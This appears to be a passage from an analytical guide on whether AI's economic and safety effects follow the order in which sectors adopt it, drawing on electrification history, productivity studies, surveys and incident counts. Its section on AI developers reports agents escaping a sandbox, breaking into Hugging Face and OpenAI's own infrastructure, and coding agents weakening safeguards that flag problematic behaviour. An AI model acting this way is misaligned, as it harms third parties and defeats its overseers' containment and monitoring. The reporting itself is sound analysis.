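The forecast rates need a separate test. A simple one is to compare their average error with that of a baseline that adds the national rise to every sector.

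### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is combining answers to the old and new Census questions into one series. The adoption rate was 10% in October 2025 under the old question and 24.6% a year later under the new one. Combining them gives a growth rate b of about 1.1, twice the true figure, which halves every lag and makes every forecast date too early.

Sector boundaries can also change. Finland adopted a new industrial classification on 26 November 2026, and Statistics Finland's 96% figure covers publishing, content production and information services rather than the older information and communication sector. Forecasters should name the classification they use and say what happens to the forecast if the statistics office drops it. They should do the same for the survey question, which the Census Bureau has changed twice in a year.

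Forecasters tend to take too much credit for easy predictions. Information firms will almost certainly lead construction firms in AI adoption in 2027, so a forecast that gets only this right does not show that the order in which sectors adopted earlier technologies predicts anything. The useful tests are close pairs, such as manufacturing and wholesale trade, whose order could easily change within a year.

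A high forecast for a sector can be right about how many firms will adopt AI but overestimate how much it will change their work. Agrawal and colleagues point out that financial firms used AI to detect fraud better but changed little else about how they worked. Surveys still count such firms as adopters.

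## Judging whether economic effects will follow the adoption order

The first sectors to adopt a technology are often not the first to gain from it. American factories had used electric motors for more than thirty years before manufacturing productivity rose sharply, and then nearly every branch gained in the same decade. When productivity growth revived in the late 1990s, the least disputed gains were in wholesale and retail trade, which had been slow to buy computers. AI has so far had little measurable effect on output or jobs in any sector.

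### Motors on the old shafts

In a factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel usually drove every machine. It turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. The shafts kept turning even if most of the machines were idle, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses the accounts of engineers and factory owners to trace how electricity changed this.

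Electric motors changed production very little at first. Printers, clothing makers and textile mills were early users because they needed clean power and steady speeds, but they replaced only the engine. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the weaving itself did not change.

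In the 1890s some factories began to use a separate motor for each group of machines, each driving a much shorter shaft. They could shut down one department while the others ran, and they typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But the fuel for generating electricity was only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making a product, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine and removing the shafts. This required five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But it let factories arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and let in daylight through the roof. By 1901, manufacturers were often reporting to engineering societies that they got 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. These early users were probably enthusiasts,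 but even a third of that gain would have far exceeded the saving on coal.

Separate motors became the usual arrangement only after the First World War. The table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
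| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

The share of power that came from electric motors rose by about the same amount in the 1910s as in the 1920s, but output per hour rose 12% in the first decade and 72% in the second. The share was therefore a poor guide to productivity gains.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, explain why manufacturers took so long to rebuild their factories. The old plants still worked, so replacing them early did not pay. Cheap power from regional utilities arrived only between about 1914 and 1917, and the investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new, single-storey factories. Devine adds that utilities found it easier to sell power to firms building a new plant than to those that already generated their own.

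Changes in the labour market contributed to the surge along with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced workers, and the new factories made both easier.

The productivity surge of the 1920s did not follow the adoption order. Productivity growth sped up between the 1910s and the 1920s in 13 of the 14 main branches of manufacturing. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown exceptionally fast in the 1910s. Printers had more than a quarter of all the electric motor capacity in manufacturing in 1889, but their productivity growth did not speed up until the 1920s either. The depth of electrification did matter within that decade, since David and Wright found that output per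 unit of capital rose along with the share of power that came from electricity.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make the wait for gains look worse than it is. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that unrecorded investment is part of the explanation. A firm's accounts show a machine as an asset, but most co-invention consists of paying staff to redesign procedures or learn new skills, and the accounts show that spending only as wages.

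Suppose an insurance office has 100 clerks, each handling $100,000 of business a year. This example ignores the office's buildings and equipment. For two years, ten of the clerks stop their normal work to redesign the office's procedures around AI. In the third year they return to their normal work, and the new procedures let the office handle 5% more business than before.

| Year | Recorded output | Unrecorded new procedures | Measured output per clerk | True productivity (before = 100) |
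|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10.0 million | none | $100,000 | 100 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | 100 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | 100 |
| 3 | $10.5 million | none | $105,000 | 100 |

In the first two years the office produces as much as before, but a tenth of its output is new procedures that the statistics don't count. By the third year it has spent $2 million on these procedures, and they are now an input, like a machine. If renting a machine of that value would cost $500,000 a year, the office is using $10.5 million of inputs to produce $10.5 million of output. Measured productivity has fallen by 10% and then risen by 17%, while true productivity has not changed. If the new procedures had let the office handle 8% more work than it did at the start, true productivity would have risen by about 3%.

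The measured path dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a letter J. For a whole economy, the error in the yearly growth rate is

true growth − measured growth = h × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock)

Let h be the unrecorded investment that accompanies each dollar of recorded investment, and s be recorded investment as a share of output. Suppose h is 3, s is 1%, and investment in the new technology grows by 40% a year while its stock grows by 20%. The statistics then understate growth by 3 × 1% × (40% − 20%), or 0.6 percentage points a year. If investment later levels off while the stock still grows by 10% a year, they overstate growth by 0.3 points. The error disappears when investment and the stock grow at the same rate.

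To estimate h, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare companies' stock market values with the assets on their books and treat much of the excess as unrecorded investment. On this basis, they estimate that American productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017, mainly because of software. Share prices also reflect optimism and market power, so the method could overstate how much firms have invested.

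Forecasters can also use the J-curve to explain away too many poor results. A sector that adopts a technology and gains nothing might be investing for the future or wasting its money, and the productivity figures look the same in both cases. A forecaster therefore needs direct evidence of the investment, such as retrained staff and new procedures. Hidden investment also doesn't fully explain the slowdown associated with computing. Jovanovic and Rousseau found slow productivity growth early in both the electrical and computing eras, but growth had begun to decline more than a decade before 1971, when they date the start of the computing era.

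### Who gained from computers after 1995

American output per hour grew by 1.3% a year from 1973 to 1995 and then about twice as fast. Triplett and Bosworth (2003) report in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries* that growth sped up after 1995 in 15 of 22 service industries. In a later chapter, they estimate that service industries supplied 80% of information technology's contribution to the growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2001. Stiroh (2001), in *Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?*, also found a widespread acceleration and linked it to investment in information technology by the industries that used it.

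Hartwig disagrees in *Productivity Growth in Service Industries*, arguing that only one genuine service industry, wholesale and retail trade, had a lasting rise in productivity. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since an industry's productivity growth can speed up for a few years without the gain lasting.

The count of 15 out of 22 is also weaker evidence of a broad revival than it may seem. If each industry had been as likely to slow down as to speed up, 15 or more would have sped up about one time in 15. On the same assumption, the chance that at least 13 of the 14 branches of manufacturing would have sped up in the 1920s is about one in 1,100. Industries in one economy rise and fall together, so both results are somewhat more likely than these figures, but the 1920s surge was clearly broader.

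Trade, which gained on either account, was not an early user of computers, and in 1970 it was still far behind finance. *Productivity in the Services Sector* reports that by 1992 wholesale trade was the second-largest buyer of computer equipment, after financial services and ahead of business services, insurance and communications. Stiroh names both wholesale and retail trade as heavy investors in information technology. Recent investment therefore predicted trade's gains in the late 1990s much better than the 1970 adoption order did.

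Recent investment did not always predict productivity growth. Financial services bought the most computers, but banking's measured productivity had slowed sharply since 1973. *Productivity in the Services Sector* treats this as a possible measurement error. For example, a cash machine that lets a customer withdraw money at midnight is a real improvement, but it is hard to count as extra output. Banks may therefore have gained a good deal from adopting computers early without the figures showing it. We can't tell how much, which makes forecasts about finance hard to score.

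Computers also did not cause all of trade's productivity gain. McKinsey Global Institute's *US Productivity Growth, 1995-2000, Section VI* (2001) treats information technology as only one cause of the revival and credits retailers such as Walmart with part of it. The revival was also short. Wang and Pearson's *Productivity in the Slow Lane?* found that productivity growth across a wide range of industries sped up in the late 1990s, stayed fast into the early 2000s, and then slowed.

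### What AI has done so far

Yotzov and colleagues also asked their executives, between November 2025 and January 2026, how AI had affected their firms. More than 90% said AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not changed sales per employee. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%.

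A gain of 1.4% over three years is a little under half a percentage point a year, about a third of the speed-up after 1995. Executives know their own firms well but could easily be wrong about a technology that changes this fast. Their employees disagree with them about jobs, with American workers expecting AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Executives in information, communications and administrative support expected the largest productivity gains. Executives in hotels, restaurants, wholesale and retail expected the largest cuts in employment, although hotels and restaurants are near the bottom of the ranking for AI use. If these expectations are right, productivity gains will roughly follow the adoption order, but job losses will not.

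The US Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the answers.

| Effect on the firm's total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

The answers barely changed while the share of firms using AI rose several-fold, although part of that rise came from the wider question introduced in November 2025. Weighting firms by employment gives much the same result. Information, which leads in AI use, is the only sector where fewer than 92% of firms reported no change. This slightly supports the view that effects on jobs follow adoption. But the survey counts firms, not jobs, and a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not think of it as an effect of AI.

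In the same survey, 64% of firms using AI had changed nothing about the business to use it. Another 15% had trained existing staff, 15% had built new workflows and about 1% had hired someone with AI skills. Since 18% of firms used AI, fewer than 3% of all American firms had built new workflows around it. Most adopters are therefore not in the early part of a J-curve. Much like the Taftville mill, which had a new motor but kept the old shafts, they have made little of the investment that would pay off later.

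About a tenth of adopters said AI had taken over tasks that employees used to do. Within that group, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. Firms reporting a large number are still only about one in 800 in America, but effects on jobs should appear there first.

Wider use of AI within a firm seems to go with larger effects. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms using AI in more business functions performed better commercially and were more likely to report job cuts, as were firms that had invested more in AI. Once the study accounted for breadth of use and investment, workers' use of AI for their own tasks had no clear link to job cuts. These are correlations, and successful firms may simply have more money to spend on AI. Still, they suggest that the number of employees who use chatbots is a poor predictor of job losses.

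Esposito and Zhang looked for effects in official records of job creation and job loss up to the first quarter of 2026. Industries whose work is more exposed to language models had neither lost nor gained more jobs than others. Esposito and Zhang point out that their model predicts this result at the pace AI has spread so far, but that they would also see it if AI had no effect. In the model, an efficiency gain that arrives all at once cuts paid hours by 4.6%. The same gain spread over seven years cuts them by at most a quarter of a percent, and hours recover after about seven years.

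Their figures for the computing era show why an early-adopting sector can appear to lose jobs for years. They compared 84 industries by how exposed their jobs were to automation, as measured by patents. By 1982, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with job losses at established firms equal to about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment. New firms had offset less than one percentage point of that loss. By 1998, new firms seem to have offset more than half of the loss, but the estimates for that year are too uncertain to rely on. Measuring AI's effect on jobs after three years would therefore probably capture the losses but miss most of the new work. Business applications and registrations may give an earlier sign. Esposito and Zhang cite studies that found 10 to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can help with the work of founding one.

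### Many sectors or a few leaders

Early leaders matter more to a forecast if a few sectors can raise growth in the whole economy. Ding (2021) argues in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, that they usually can't. In his account, a general-purpose technology affects the whole economy only after it has spread slowly across many sectors, so the countries that overtake others economically after a technological revolution are those that train enough people to use it. The standard explanation is that countries do so by dominating a new, fast-growing industry and collecting monopoly profits from it.

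Ding's most recent historical case is Japan. Its leading industries grew faster than America's between 1960 and 1990, and it dominated the production of key information technologies. But the United States was ahead in spreading computers through the rest of its economy, and the gap widened in the 1990s, when Japan stopped catching up in productivity. Japan's financial crisis in those years is a rival explanation for why it stopped catching up. Ding compares countries in three periods, so his cases do not show which sector will gain first, but they suggest that forecasters of national growth should watch the middle and bottom of the adoption order at least as closely as the top.

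David and Wright describe the opposite possibility with an image from the economist Arnold Harberger, who compared productivity growth to yeast, which raises the whole loaf, or to mushrooms, which come up in scattered places. He found that growth in American industries in the late twentieth century was more like mushrooms. Hartwig's account of the 1990s, in which one service industry kept its gains, is close to this pattern.

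A few leading sectors can add to national growth if they are large enough. If a sector with a tenth of national output becomes 10% more productive, national productivity rises by about 1%. The rest of the economy would have to become about 1.1% more productive to have the same effect. But Harberger's mushroom pattern comes from a period of slow growth, while the surge of the 1920s was broad. This favours Ding's view of AI's effect on the economy as a whole. It is weaker evidence about individual sectors, because a leading sector could gain a great deal without changing the national figures much.

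### From an adoption forecast to an impact forecast

Predicting output or jobs from an adoption forecast, such as 52% of finance firms using AI by late 2027, requires answering four more questions about each sector.

1. How large is the sector? Its gains affect the national total in proportion to its share of output or working hours.
2. How much of the work at firms that use AI depends on it? The number of business functions that use AI is a better sign than the number of staff with accounts.
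3. How many of those firms have rebuilt their procedures? New workflows and retraining are direct evidence. A sector with many new firms may move faster, as the factories built in the 1920s did.
4. How much more will customers buy if the product gets cheaper? This decides whether higher productivity means fewer jobs or more.

On the fourth question, if prices fall as much as costs do, the change in jobs is roughly (e − 1) × the productivity gain, where e is the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. Jobs therefore fall if e is below 1. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected output to rise by 0.8% and productivity by 1.4%, which implies an e of about 0.6.

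The invented figures below compare a small sector that leads in AI use with a large one that lags.

| | Leading sector | Lagging sector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the country's working hours | 5% | 15% |
| Share of the sector's hours worked at firms that use AI | 60% | 25% |
| Share of those hours at firms that have rebuilt their procedures | 20% | 50% |
| Share of the work there that depends on AI | 50% | 40% |
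| Time saved on that work | 40% | 40% |
| **Hours saved in the sector** | **2.4%** | **2.0%** |
| **Hours saved in the whole country** | **0.12%** | **0.30%** |
| Rise in sales for each 1% fall in price | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| **Approximate change in the sector's jobs** | **+1.2%** | **−1.0%** |

The leading sector has more than twice the adoption rate, but it saves only a slightly larger share of its hours because few of its firms have rebuilt their procedures. The lagging sector adds more to the country's total hours saved because it is three times as large, and it is the sector that loses jobs. Small changes in the assumptions would alter this result. If half of the leading sector's AI-using firms had also rebuilt their procedures, the share of hours it saves would rise to 6%, and it would add as much to the country's total as the lagging sector.

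An impact forecast also needs a later date than the adoption forecast it's based on. The 1920s surge began about 25 years after electricity reached 1% use in the median branch of manufacturing, and the 1995 revival began 24 years after computing reached the same point. The wait could well be much shorter for AI, because two cases are too few to establish a rule and AI doesn't have to wait for factory buildings to wear out. A forecaster could keep the 2027 date for adoption but score the productivity and jobs forecasts several times over the following ten years.

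## Judging whether safety effects will follow the adoption order

Accidents caused by AI errors should roughly follow the adoption order, adjusted for how much damage an error can do in each sector. Other harms need not follow it. For example, a criminal can use AI to steal records from a school that has never used it, and one of the most closely investigated AI incidents of 2026 began at an AI developer rather than at a customer.

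### Whose use of AI matters

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Malfunctions include both everyday unreliability and loss of control over AI systems. A forecast by sector needs to separate these, because unreliability matters wherever people use AI, whereas loss of control depends first on what AI developers do. The table sorts harms by whose use of AI they depend on.

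| Kind of harm | Example | Whose use of AI it depends on | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in use | Hospital software recommends the wrong dose | The organisation that makes the error | Follows use, multiplied by stakes |
| Failures of shared software and suppliers | A flaw in a program that thousands of firms run | The supplier, or whoever finds the flaw | Many sectors at once |
| Deliberate misuse | A criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a school's staff | The attacker | Perhaps the weakest defences first |
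| Loss of control | AI agents get out of a test environment | The developer, and later customers who give AI wide access | AI developers first |

Shared software can concentrate harm in fewer, larger failures. Suppose 100 banks each have their own fraud-detection system, and each system has a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average one bank a year has a bad failure, and the chance of ten having one in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 rent the same system, the adoption rate and the average number of failures stay the same, but the failures happen at all 100 banks at once, about once a century.

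AI can affect the security of firms that have not adopted it, through software they share with other firms. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI models. A bakery whose website ran on PHP could have been as exposed as a bank, even if it did not use AI.

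AI misuse can also harm victims who haven't adopted AI. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists best known for predicting that AI will spread slowly, don't expect slow adoption to protect anyone from attackers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they point out that an attacker can skip the slow work of changing an organisation, and they name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended. A biological attack would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so AI removes only some of the obstacles.

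Defenders, however, do have to adopt AI. A software company can use it to search its own systems for weaknesses before an attacker does, but a small town's water department may have nobody who could run the search or fix what it found. The harm from misuse could therefore fall most heavily on sectors near the bottom of the adoption order. This is an inference from which sectors have technical staff. Attackers also seek money, which would draw them back towards banks.

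### A low-use sector with more expected harm

The expected harm from errors in a sector is a product of five numbers:

expected harm = pieces of work × share that AI handles × AI's error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × cost of an uncaught error

The invented figures below compare advertising agencies, which use AI heavily, with hospitals that use it to suggest doses of medicine.

| | Advertising agencies | Hospitals |
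|---|---|---|
| Pieces of work a year | 10 million adverts | 10 million doses |
| Share that AI handles | 60% | 5% |
| AI's error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of errors that nobody catches | 50% | 10% |
| Uncaught errors | 30,000 | 500 |
| Average cost of an uncaught error | $500 | $100,000 |
| **Expected harm** | **$15 million** | **$50 million** |

Hospitals use AI for a twelfth as much of their work as the agencies do and let through a sixtieth as many errors, but their expected harm is more than three times as high. It would equal the agencies' even if AI handled only 1.5% of hospital doses. Raising that share from 5% to 10% would add $50 million in expected harm, compared with $10 million if AI took over all the agencies' work.

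The harm depends just as much on how well nurses check the software's output. If they came to trust the software and missed 20% of its errors instead of 10%, the harm would double without any change in the hospital's use of AI, so a survey of adoption would not show the increase.

These figures also leave out the mistakes that people make without AI. If staff working alone would have let through 600 wrong doses among the same 500,000, the software would have prevented 100 errors and saved $10 million, even though a count of AI accidents would include 500. Adoption can therefore raise the number of AI incidents in a sector while making its patients safer.

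### The case that high stakes slow adoption

If organisations hold back where mistakes do the most harm, the hospitals in the example will stay at 5% for a long time, and serious accidents will arrive slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to arrive, and distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. In their view, products and habits can't change suddenly, even if methods do.

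Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from about 50 machine learning applications that predict people's behavior to make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal risk, insurance risk and child maltreatment. Most of these systems still rely on decades-old statistical methods, usually simple regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none uses modern methods of the kind behind chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because the more complicated a model is, the harder it is to foresee what could go wrong once people rely on it.

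They give the example of a tool that Epic, a hospital software supplier, made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor had already spotted the sepsis.

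Regulators also slow adoption. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and aviation authorities have held AI to existing safety standards. Systems improve slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because developers can't let them make thousands of errors. A program can master chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of road testing could go beyond the last. A critical response, *AI is not normal technology*, rejects the idea that AI is a normal technology overall but accepts that adoption in safety-critical fields is slow.

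Narayanan and Kapoor also expect careless firms to lose out in the market. Among four self-driving car companies, they rate Waymo the most cautious and the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, and Tesla, which they class as aggressive, is still in business. They concede that this mechanism failed for social media, where it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. It should work best in sectors where it is easy to tell who caused an accident.

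The sepsis tool both supports and weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's case. It shows why hospitals ought to be cautious, but hospitals installed it before anyone discovered how badly it worked. The 50 decision systems raise a similar problem, because Narayanan and Kapoor say that such uses have proliferated. High-stakes organisations have been slow to adopt new methods, but many adopted automated prediction long ago, and an error in an old regression can deny someone a benefit as easily as an error in a new model. AI adoption therefore looks slower if the old systems don't count as AI.

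### Health care, finance, utilities and government

The claim that adoption is slowest where stakes are highest does not hold for whole sectors. American finance firms and European utilities are among the leading users of AI, and American health care firms use it slightly more than average. Construction is dangerous and adopts late, which fits the claim, but restaurants adopt later than banks for reasons that have little to do with safety.

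Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that their claim is about high-stakes tasks, so a bank that uses AI only to draft adverts doesn't contradict it. The surveys can't settle this because they don't record whether a firm also uses AI for high-stakes decisions, such as which patient a doctor sees first.

In health care, safe tasks are also hard to separate from risky ones. Suppose a clinic uses AI only for office work such as summarising referral letters. If a summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy and a doctor short of time reads it instead of the letter, the error can affect a prescription even though the clinic never chose to use AI for prescribing. Much of health care's recent adoption probably consists of this sort of writing, so its high-stakes use may be larger than anyone has reported.

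Finance offers a clearer counterexample. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Traders had quickly automated a task with large consequences, and much of the protection came afterwards, as new circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the episode as proof that regulators can respond, but it is equally good evidence that the accident can come first. Competition pushed traders to automate because they gain from being a fraction of a second faster than their rivals, whereas a hospital gains little by diagnosing sepsis sooner than a nearby hospital.

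The evidence on utilities is thin. The European figure does not distinguish between a power company that uses a chatbot to answer customers' emails and one that uses AI to balance the grid. An attack on a poorly defended grid may be a more immediate danger than a mistake by the grid's own AI.

Government is harder still to judge, because the main American survey leaves it out. Predictions about crime and child maltreatment mostly serve government decisions. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that regulators were applying sector rules to predictive systems in public benefits, employment, credit and housing for years before ChatGPT. Government agencies were therefore early users of automated prediction in high-stakes work, even if they are late users of chatbots.

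Narayanan and Kapoor argue that high stakes slow adoption, but they exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and what they call unique dynamics. Their argument is therefore untested in the armed forces, which had the first computers and face the highest stakes in government. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the usual constraints on adoption are weaker there. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, that the government refused any restrictions, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

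### AI developers as the first adopters

AI developers use their own products earlier and more deeply than their customers do. Official statistics count them among the many thousands of information or professional services firms, and they are too few to noticeably change a sector's average. A forecaster who looks only at sector adoption rates will therefore miss the first adopters.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures this use, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Estimated success rates ranged from 79% for watching training runs for problems to 25% for writing the code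 that serves models to users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone. If researchers learned to hand over the easier tasks, part of the doubling comes from better delegation. This hardly matters for a forecast of adoption, because learning what to delegate is a form of co-invention.

In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year, although OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own models. Asked hypothetically, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents. By contrast, about two-thirds of American firms that use AI have changed nothing about their business to do so.

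Early and deep use has already led to a serious incident. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No customer had deployed the agents, and Hugging Face had not chosen to use them. Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May OpenAI had seen models escape their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and had let the evaluation run. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that on 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure.

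This is a problem for one part of the normal-technology argument. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. They also expect organisations to test a system in unimportant settings before trusting it with important ones. In July the test itself was dangerous, because the agents being tested could reach another company's real computers.

But the incident supports them in another respect. They favour ordinary engineering remedies, such as giving a system access only to what it needs and halting it automatically when something goes wrong, and better use of these might well have stopped the break-in. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer et al., 2026) similarly objects to calling the agents "rogue" and urges investigators to examine the test environment and management's decisions. It lists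 inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. However, even an accident with ordinary causes can happen years before the adoption order would suggest.

Using AI to build AI creates further risks of this kind. EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's disclosure on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Safety work grew too. OpenAI's tally of contributions to it rose 77% from January to September, partly because of the July incident.

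*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models' AI research abilities are also becoming harder to measure. A year-old forecast for construction or hotels can still be useful, but one for AI developers probably can't.

Loss of control starts with a few developers, but the possible harm grows as firms across the economy use AI more deeply. An AI system that slips out of control can do more damage if thousands of firms have given AI agents access to their payments, customer records or machinery.

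### Counting incidents by sector

Existing counts of AI incidents are a poor guide to whether safety effects will follow the adoption order, though good counts by sector should settle much of the question. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, uses a classification that records the sector where each incident happened, but other projects sort incidents differently. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups news reports into 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that rates incidents by type of risk and severity, so a fatal crash doesn't count the same as a rude chatbot reply.

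The larger problem is which incidents get into the databases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters. Someone must recognise the harm as an AI failure, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The biases at each stage multiply. In the invented example below, two sectors each have 1,000 actual incidents.

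| | Consumer chatbots | Automated benefit decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Recognised as an AI failure | 50% | 10% |
| Reported | 40% | 20% |
| Picked up by the database | 50% | 20% |
| Within its definition | 90% | 90% |
| **Incidents in the database** | **90** | **about 4** |

No filter favours chatbots by more than five to one, but together the filters produce a 25-to-one gap in recorded incidents between sectors where the same number occurred. A person who loses a benefit may never learn that software made the decision, whereas anyone can post a screenshot of a chatbot. Under the same framework, regulated sectors and fashionable subjects should be over-represented, so aviation may look more dangerous partly because its regulators investigate.

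*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors. Among companies that file such disclosures, only Alphabet, Google's parent, is linked to more incidents than OpenAI, which is private. The private companies with the next most incidents are TikTok, Anthropic and X. All of these are technology businesses with large English-speaking audiences, which news-based databases probably over-represent, according to the study. They are also early adopters of AI, so the counts match the adoption order, but they would match it even if harm were spread evenly.

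The ranking also depends on which party's sector an incident is counted under. If a criminal uses a chatbot to imitate a bank manager and empty a builder's account, the incident could count under information, finance or construction. *Whose Risks Count?* links incidents to the provider and the deployer of the AI system, which suits a study of corporate disclosure, but a regulator who wants to protect builders needs a count by victim.

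Trends over time are also hard to interpret. The database added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*), but some came from working through older reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that public attention inflates the counts while growing familiarity lowers them, and that under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect.

Company reports don't supply the missing evidence. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) searched the annual reports of 1,362 companies and confirmed only five passages, in four reports, that described an actual incident caused by AI. Finance had the most mentions of AI, but it also accounted for 461 of the companies, 292 of which were investment funds rather than operating businesses.

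### When the rules arrive

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest ordinary duties for "high-risk" AI. This category covers uses in listed fields, including hiring, credit scoring, education, policing, public benefits and critical infrastructure, and AI components of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and machinery. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed fields, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

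The Act covers particular uses of AI rather than ranking sectors. A bank has no high-risk duties when it drafts adverts with AI, but it does when it uses AI to score loan applicants. This is closer to the hospital example, in which stakes count as well as use.

The share of European firms using AI was 20% in 2025. At the growth rate from the earlier forecast, it would reach about 29% in 2026 and 45% by the end of 2027. The postponement would therefore let AI use grow by roughly another 16 points before the duties for listed fields begin. Only a small part of that growth will be in high-risk uses, and the surveys don't measure how much.

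The listed fields all have the same starting date, although they are at very different points in the adoption order. The delay probably matters most in finance and utilities, where many firms already use AI, and least in fields where few do. The later date for products may matter less than it seems, since medical devices already have to meet safety law. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that heavy rules slow adoption, and they call worries about excessive bureaucracy credible. If heavy rules do slow adoption, the delay could speed it up in some of these fields, and forecasters can't treat the adoption order as independent of the rules.

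Elsewhere, rules were in place before the technology arrived, as with the American rules on predictive systems, which already applied to credit and hiring when chatbots appeared. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* warns that regulators designed their tools around the features of predictive AI, so they will need new ones to enforce the law against generative AI. An inspector can test a loan-scoring model on a thousand past applications, but a chatbot is much harder to test because it might say something different to each applicant.

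Constantin reports that Europe's rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames for the July incident. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, which is when developers first run their most capable agents.

### What a regulator can use

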